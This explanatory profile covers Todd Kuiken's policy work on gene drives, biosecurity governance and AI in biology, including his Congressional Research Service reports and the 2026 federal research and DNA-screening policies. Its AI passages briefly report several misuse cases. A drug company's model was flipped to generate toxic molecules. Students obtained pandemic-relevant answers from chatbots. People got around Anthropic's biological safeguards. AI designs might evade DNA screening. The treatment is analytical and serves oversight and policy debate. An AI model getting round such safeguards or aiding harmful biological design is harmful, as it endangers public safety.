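iGEM's simplest safeguard, the ban on release, is useless for a gene drive that is meant for the wild. At NC State, Kuiken worked with Genetic Biocontrol of Invasive Rodents, a partnership that studies whether gene drives could rid islands of mice and rats. Invasive rodents eat the eggs and chicks of seabirds. Conservationists usually remove them with poison bait, which can kill other animals and is difficult to use where people live.

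In a 2020 paper led by Megan Serr, *Scenario analysis on the use of rodenticides and sex-biasing gene drives*, Kuiken and five colleagues compared poison with a "sex-biasing" gene drive, which makes most offspring one sex so that the population runs short of mates. Suppose each female in a stable mouse population raises one daughter and one son that survive to breed. If every mouse carries a drive that makes nine in ten pups male, she leaves an average of 0.2 daughters instead of one. The number of females then falls by 80 percent each generation, so 10,000 females become about three after five generations.

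A real mouse population would last longer because the drive has to spread before it has its full effect, and as numbers fall, the survivors have more food and may raise more young. Scenario analysis suits this choice because nobody had released a mouse carrying the drive, so there were no field results to compare with those from poison. The risks also differ, because leftover bait eventually breaks down, while a mouse that reaches the mainland by boat could carry the drive into a population that nobody intended to remove.

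The neighbors therefore have an interest in the decision. In *Articulating free, prior and informed consent for engineered gene drives* (2019), Dalton George, Kuiken and Jason Delborne took up a principle from the law on Indigenous peoples' rights. It holds that a community should be able to agree to or refuse a project on its land without pressure, before the work begins and with a proper understanding of the likely effects. They argued that developers should seek consent repeatedly and share power with communities over how a gene drive is designed. Consulting a community early would let it ask for a different mouse instead of only accepting or rejecting a finished one.

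The principle fits a mine better than a gene drive, which may cross boundaries and be impossible to recall. A mine has a boundary, so it is fairly clear whom to ask, and the company can stop digging if the community changes its mind. More consultation also doesn't settle what to do if one island agrees and the next refuses. If every community has a veto, a single refusal could leave the seabirds unprotected from the mice, but if none has, some people will have their surroundings altered against their will.

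Someone could also release a gene drive without asking for consent. Kuiken raised this possibility in a 2017 book chapter, "Vigilante Environmentalism: Are Gene Drives Changing How We Value and Govern Ecosystems?" In a 2019 talk, he asked how to govern ecosystems in an era of "'new' eco-radicals". Since a small release might be enough, a vigilante's main obstacle is making a drive that works. Even the Minnesota team, which had a university's support, made only some of the parts.

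### Advising conservationists and the United Nations

Kuiken also served on the synthetic biology task force of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and conservation groups. In 2019 the IUCN published *Genetic Frontiers for Conservation*, which Kuiken's NC State biography calls the first comprehensive assessment of the subject. Kuiken coauthored two chapters. One, written with Kevin Esvelt and two others, was about how synthetic biology and gene drives relate to conservation. The other covered products that are made for other purposes but affect wildlife. For example, drug companies use an extract of horseshoe crab blood to test injectable medicines for contamination, and a synthetic substitute could spare the crabs.

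In *Governance of synthetic biology and biodiversity conservation*, Slobodian, Winter and colleagues examined the rules that already apply, including national law and Indigenous governance. The dispute continued after Kuiken left NC State. The Genetic Engineering and Society Center reported that a proposed moratorium on gene drives failed at the IUCN's congress in October 2025.

Kuiken sat on two United Nations expert groups under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty on conserving living things and sharing the benefits of their genetic resources. These temporary panels advise the treaty's member governments but can't approve or forbid the release of modified organisms. The group on synthetic biology reviews new developments, their possible effects on biodiversity and whether existing rules cover them. The group on risk assessment works under the Cartagena Protocol, an agreement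 on the safe handling and movement of living modified organisms. The group advised on whether countries needed more guidance for assessing particular kinds of organism, such as those with gene drives.

Kuiken's biographies don't date either appointment. According to his NC State biography, his Wilson Center work helped him get the first. He already held it when the Global Community Biosummit, a meeting of community biologists, published a biography that mentions the 2017 grant. The risk assessment post came later, between November 2018, when governments created that group, and May 2020, when Kuiken listed it on his CV.

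At the November 2018 meetings, governments agreed to limits on gene drives but rejected a moratorium. They called for precaution and, where appropriate, for the consent of Indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected. The words "where appropriate" left each country a good deal of discretion over when to seek consent. In *Biology in (or creating?) a World Without Borders*, Kuiken (2019) attributed part of the difficulty to timing, because the technology has changed by the time governments reach a consensus, if they do.

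The UN Food and Agriculture Organization commissioned Kuiken and three colleagues to write a report, published in 2017, on how new technology would affect its plant treaty, under which countries share seeds and other crop material. A plant breeder who takes a seed sample from the shared pool accepts conditions, which can include paying into a common fund if a commercial product results. But a company may be able to avoid these conditions by downloading a plant's DNA sequence and making the useful gene itself instead of requesting the seed.

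## What does Kuiken do at the Congressional Research Service, and what do the reports say about AI?

Since about 2021, Kuiken has written for the US Congress at the Congressional Research Service (CRS). CRS works solely under Congress's direction and, in the disclaimer to Kuiken's 2023 report on AI, describes itself as "nonpartisan shared staff" to committees and members. Its analysts explain a subject, set out the main arguments and list what Congress could do, but they don't recommend any of the options. Senators who disagree about whether to ban or fund a kind of experiment can therefore use the same report.

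Readers therefore can't assume that these reports express Kuiken's own views. In his earlier work at the Wilson Center and NC State, he argued under his own name, for instance that amateur biologists could largely police themselves. In a CRS report, "some have argued" introduces somebody else's claim, and "Congress may consider" introduces an option. Kuiken may list a ban without wanting one, or self-governance without still favoring it.

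Kuiken now regularly works on AI at CRS, alongside biotechnology and fusion energy. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the agency's publications on AI, and Kuiken's name is on four of the five entries on the biological sciences.

### Risky viruses and fusion reactors

*Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (Kuiken, 2022) defines a gain of function as any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. By that definition, a mutation that lets yeast digest a new sugar is a gain of function. The policy dispute is about a much smaller set of experiments, on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. It began in 2011 with two H5N1 bird flu projects that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded.

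Kuiken has updated the report several times. The July 2025 version, the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), summarizes the arguments for and against the research. Supporters argue that viruses will mutate anyway and that knowing which mutations matter could help scientists prepare vaccines. Critics answer that the research hasn't led to such countermeasures, that computer modeling could be as effective, and that one accident could harm people around the world.

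Which experiments count depends on the definition. In 2014 the White House paused funding for some of these experiments. Researchers on one NIH-funded project gave a bat coronavirus the surface proteins of other coronaviruses, and the altered virus could infect human cells. Some critics thought the pause should have covered this work, but others replied that the original virus could infect human cells too, so the researchers hadn't made it more transmissible. NIH reportedly concluded that the pause didn't apply.

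In the 2022 summary, Kuiken stated directly that an accident or deliberate misuse could affect the public, perhaps globally. The March 2025 version attributes this disputed claim to critics, who "further argue" it, and CRS takes no position of its own.

The options in the July 2025 version range from keeping the current system to cutting off funding. Congress could also set standards for laboratory design, pay for safer alternatives, involve the public more, or bring the overlapping federal rules together. It was unclear at the time which rules applied, because on May 5, 2025, the White House had ordered the replacement of a new oversight policy the day before it was due to take effect.

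Fusion raises a different kind of uncertainty because nobody has yet built a commercial plant to regulate. In *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy*, Kuiken explained that a plant must heat its fuel to about 100 million degrees Celsius, sustain the reaction until it releases more energy than went in, and convert the surplus into a usable form, such as electricity. In 2022, a fusion reaction at the National Ignition Facility in California released more energy than the lasers had delivered to the fuel. That comparison left out the much larger amount of energy needed to run the lasers.

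Investors put $2.2 billion into private fusion companies in 2025, and most companies in an industry survey expected a commercially viable plant by 2035. Kuiken noted that the timing "may be difficult to predict". Researchers hope AI can simulate how reactor materials wear out and how a reactor might breed its own fuel.

People in a federal watchdog's focus groups wanted sufficient regulation before they would be comfortable with a fusion plant nearby. Kuiken couldn't determine whether any federal fusion money had funded work on public opinion, and he listed field hearings as one option for Congress.

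### What does AI add to biology?

Kuiken's longest discussion of AI is the November 2023 report. By then, machine learning was an established tool in biology, partly because laboratories were producing more genetic data than people could interpret on their own. One analysis had counted more than 1,700 biological databases. AI can search such data for the genes behind a trait, but its results depend on the data's quality.

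AI can also help predict and design the shapes of proteins, the molecules that carry out most of a cell's functions. Experiments had revealed the structures of around 100,000 proteins, a tiny fraction of the billions of known sequences. In 2021, researchers showed that AlphaFold, a program from Google's DeepMind, could predict structures accurately even when no similar structure was known. A 2022 study suggested that AI could design proteins unlike any found in nature. A researcher can then start with the job a protein should do, such as blocking a virus, and look for a structure that might do it.

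AI can also take over some laboratory work, so that a less experienced person can carry out a procedure that once required years of practice, perhaps by sending instructions to a remote automated laboratory. Kuiken calls this "de-skilling." In one study, researchers used language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, to turn written instructions into code for laboratory robots. Preliminary results suggested that the models could interpret and carry out tasks about as well as a graduate student working under a professor, but they struggled with longer instructions. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so they may no longer have that weakness.

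Kuiken returned to the subject in a lecture at NC State on April 15, 2025. In the lecture's abstract, *AI in the Biological Sciences* (Kuiken, 2025), he listed experiment design and equipment protocols among the "de-skilling" uses of AI. He wrote that AI, combined with other technologies, can lower technical and knowledge barriers and so give more people certain capabilities. That could help a small laboratory that can't afford a specialist, but also someone with bad intentions.

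De-skilling also affects the older argument about amateurs. The 2013 survey of DIY biologists offered some reassurance, on the ground that making a novel pathogen took an experienced virologist. That reassurance weakens as the work requires less skill. In 2023 Kuiken called the severity of the problem "an open debate".

### Why a design isn't yet a danger

One example in the 2023 report is an experiment by Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug company. Its AI model normally avoided toxic molecules. The company changed the model to favor them, and in less than six hours it generated 40,000 designs that met the chosen threshold. These included known chemical weapons and new molecules that the model predicted would be even more toxic. The company didn't try to make any of them.

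Kuiken stressed that such a list is far from a weapon. A design is a prediction, and researchers have to synthesize the new protein and test it, usually in the bacterium *E. coli*, to find out whether it works. Most past predictions had been wrong, and even a protein with the right structure might not function in a living organism. Drug designers face the same obstacle.

This is a good reason not to count 40,000 designs as 40,000 weapons, but the obstacle shrinks as the models improve. If one design in a hundred works, a laboratory needs to test about a hundred, on average, to find one, compared with about five if one in five works. Kuiken noted that more accurate predictions could speed up protein engineering in this way. Better models reduce the testing needed for everyone who uses them, but users still need materials, equipment and some ability to run the tests.

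Chatbots raise a similar question about information. Students in an MIT course asked chatbots for information that could help someone cause a pandemic, and got relevant answers. The researchers who described the exercise thought restrictions might be necessary. Kuiken pointed out that others may object that having information isn't the same as having the scientific skill to use it. The exercise tested only whether students could get the information, so it can't settle that disagreement.

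### The choices for Congress

Kuiken wrote that Congress could regulate AI across all its uses in research, write rules case by case for particular tools or products, or decide that existing biosafety and biosecurity rules were enough. Case-by-case rules can fit the danger more closely, but the kinds of tools they cover may not stay separate. Some experts want to treat chatbots that suggest experiments differently from specialized tools that design molecules, but companies often develop the two together. Google Cloud and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, for example, had just announced plans for a platform that combined AI, biological data and an automated laboratory.

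Congress would also have to decide when oversight should happen. A rule could apply to basic research, to a prototype or just before a product's release. An early check might stop a dangerous project before anyone builds anything, but at that stage it is harder to know what the project will produce.

For the checking, Congress could create an agency for AI, give existing agencies more authority, or rely on self-governance. Kuiken compared the second option to the arrangement for biotechnology, under which three agencies have divided the work since 1986. An example of self-governance is the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of DNA companies that screen their customers' orders.

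Each way of limiting AI has a cost:

- **Training data.** Keeping data about dangerous organisms out of a model might stop it from designing certain toxins. It might also stop the model from finding new drugs. Much of the data is already in public databases, in scientific papers and in models that developers have trained.
- **Access.** Developers could make users register or prove who they are, and could report worrying requests to a federal agency. Under "structured access", a developer keeps control over how people use, change and copy the model. That is hard to do once copies are in other people's hands.
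- **Capabilities.** A developer could block some functions, or require a person to approve certain experiments before the system continues. Blocking a function also removes it from researchers with a good use for it.

Controls could instead apply to the equipment that turns a design into DNA, not to the AI, because every harmful biological design has to go through that step. Many existing rules, however, apply only to researchers who receive federal money. Kuiken raised the possibility of giving agencies authority to review work regardless of who funds it.

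### Two overdue policies

The Congressional Research Service published Kuiken's next written analysis of AI and biosecurity, the much shorter *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, on July 16, 2026. It dealt partly with two policy changes that the White House had ordered on May 5, 2025. The rules on screening DNA orders were to be revised or replaced within 90 days, and the rules on risky pathogen research within 120. More than ten months after the later deadline, CRS wrote that it "has not been able to determine" whether either had happened.

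The research policy is dated July 20, four days after the July version of Kuiken's analysis, and became public on July 28. The screening policy followed on November 5. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), Kuiken's updated analysis of November 16, covers both policies. The agency's publication list, revised four days later, names Kuiken as the author.

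| | Research policy | Screening policy |
|---|---|---|
| Date | July 20, 2026 | November 5, 2026 |
| Whom it binds | Researchers and institutions with federal life sciences funding, and the agencies that fund them | Recipients of that funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them |
| Main rule | No federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research | Buy synthetic DNA, RNA and synthesis machines only from certified suppliers |
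| Main gaps | Institutions without federal funding; most purely computational work | Private buyers; developers of AI models and design tools |
| Longest loss of eligibility for funding | Five years | Five years |
| Timing | Agencies have 180 days to issue guidance | Full force in October 2027 |

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment. Under the policy, research is "dangerous" if it could seriously harm society and it seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes. Cobb (2026) explained in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier federal frameworks relied on a limited list of regulated pathogens. At iGEM, the Minnesota students' gene drive had exposed the weakness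 of such lists.

A broader definition requires more judgment. Research that only "could potentially" lead to one of the outcomes may still receive federal money if an independent board finds that it is not the prohibited kind. The researcher makes the first assessment and has a grant at stake. The board may audit up to a quarter of the proposals for which researchers declared no such risk.

For AI, the important distinction is between designing an organism and making it. Suppose a university team uses an AI model to design a more transmissible virus. If the work stays on the computer, the policy doesn't prohibit it, unless it involves a country, institution or person on a federal list of concern. If the team applies for a grant to build the virus, the policy applies. A private company without federal funding could do both, though the government "strongly" encourages it to adopt equivalent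 oversight and warns that not doing so may count against it if it later seeks federal money. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping such research nationwide would require a new law.

This boundary fits Kuiken's point that a design can't do anything until someone makes it. It also leaves the design file uncontrolled, so someone the policy doesn't cover could build from it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) highlighted the administration's alternative to a ban, an interagency group that will follow developments in AI and biology.

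### What happens to a DNA order?

Nucleic acid synthesis screening means checking orders for made-to-order DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, for signs of danger. Under the November policy, an order from a federally funded laboratory will go through these steps:

1. The laboratory chooses a supplier from a public list that the health department maintains.
2. The supplier verifies the customer. If the order is at least 50 nucleotides long (nucleotides are the "letters" of DNA and RNA), it sends the sequence to a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
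3. The screener looks for sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins and reports flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. The supplier reports any concern it can't resolve.
4. The supplier keeps the records for at least eight years.

Some laboratories have benchtop machines that make DNA. New machines will have to block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, apart from limited offline use. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers mostly vouched for their own compliance, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, but NIST will now test them.

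AI complicates the third step because a model might design a molecule that acts like a known toxin but has an unfamiliar sequence. NIST has warned that current screening tools could miss such designs, and its testing may expose the problem but won't necessarily lead to a solution.

The policy places duties on DNA suppliers and their customers but, as the Congressional Research Service observed, "not necessarily" on the developers of AI models. In July Kuiken had made a similar point about an open letter that asked Congress to make screening mandatory. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI executives were asking for rules that would mainly bind another industry, though leaders of American DNA companies signed too.

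The November version also puts more emphasis on what AI is already doing in biology. Kuiken wrote in July that AI "could be used" with biological design tools to help design drugs, and in November that it "is being used" for this. He removed a quotation from the Nobel laureate Jennifer Doudna, who had said in June that she wasn't seeing chatbots come up with brand-new ideas. He added Anthropic's September disclosure that people had got around the biological safeguards on its models. Anthropic described them as working scientists and didn't assert that they meant harm, so the episode is evidence that the safeguards were imperfect, but not that anyone was building a weapon. In both versions, he cautions that AI-generated designs may not work.

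Private buyers are the largest gap in the screening policy. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, point out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. A future administration could also revise the policy. The specialists want Congress to cover every supplier by combining two bills, including S. 3741, which Kuiken had described in July.

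In the November version, Kuiken writes that Congress "may also consider" writing the two policies into law or developing an alternative, or it may continue to leave the matter to the executive branch and oversee how agencies carry the policies out. The next Congress will convene in January 2027, nine months before the screening policy takes full effect.
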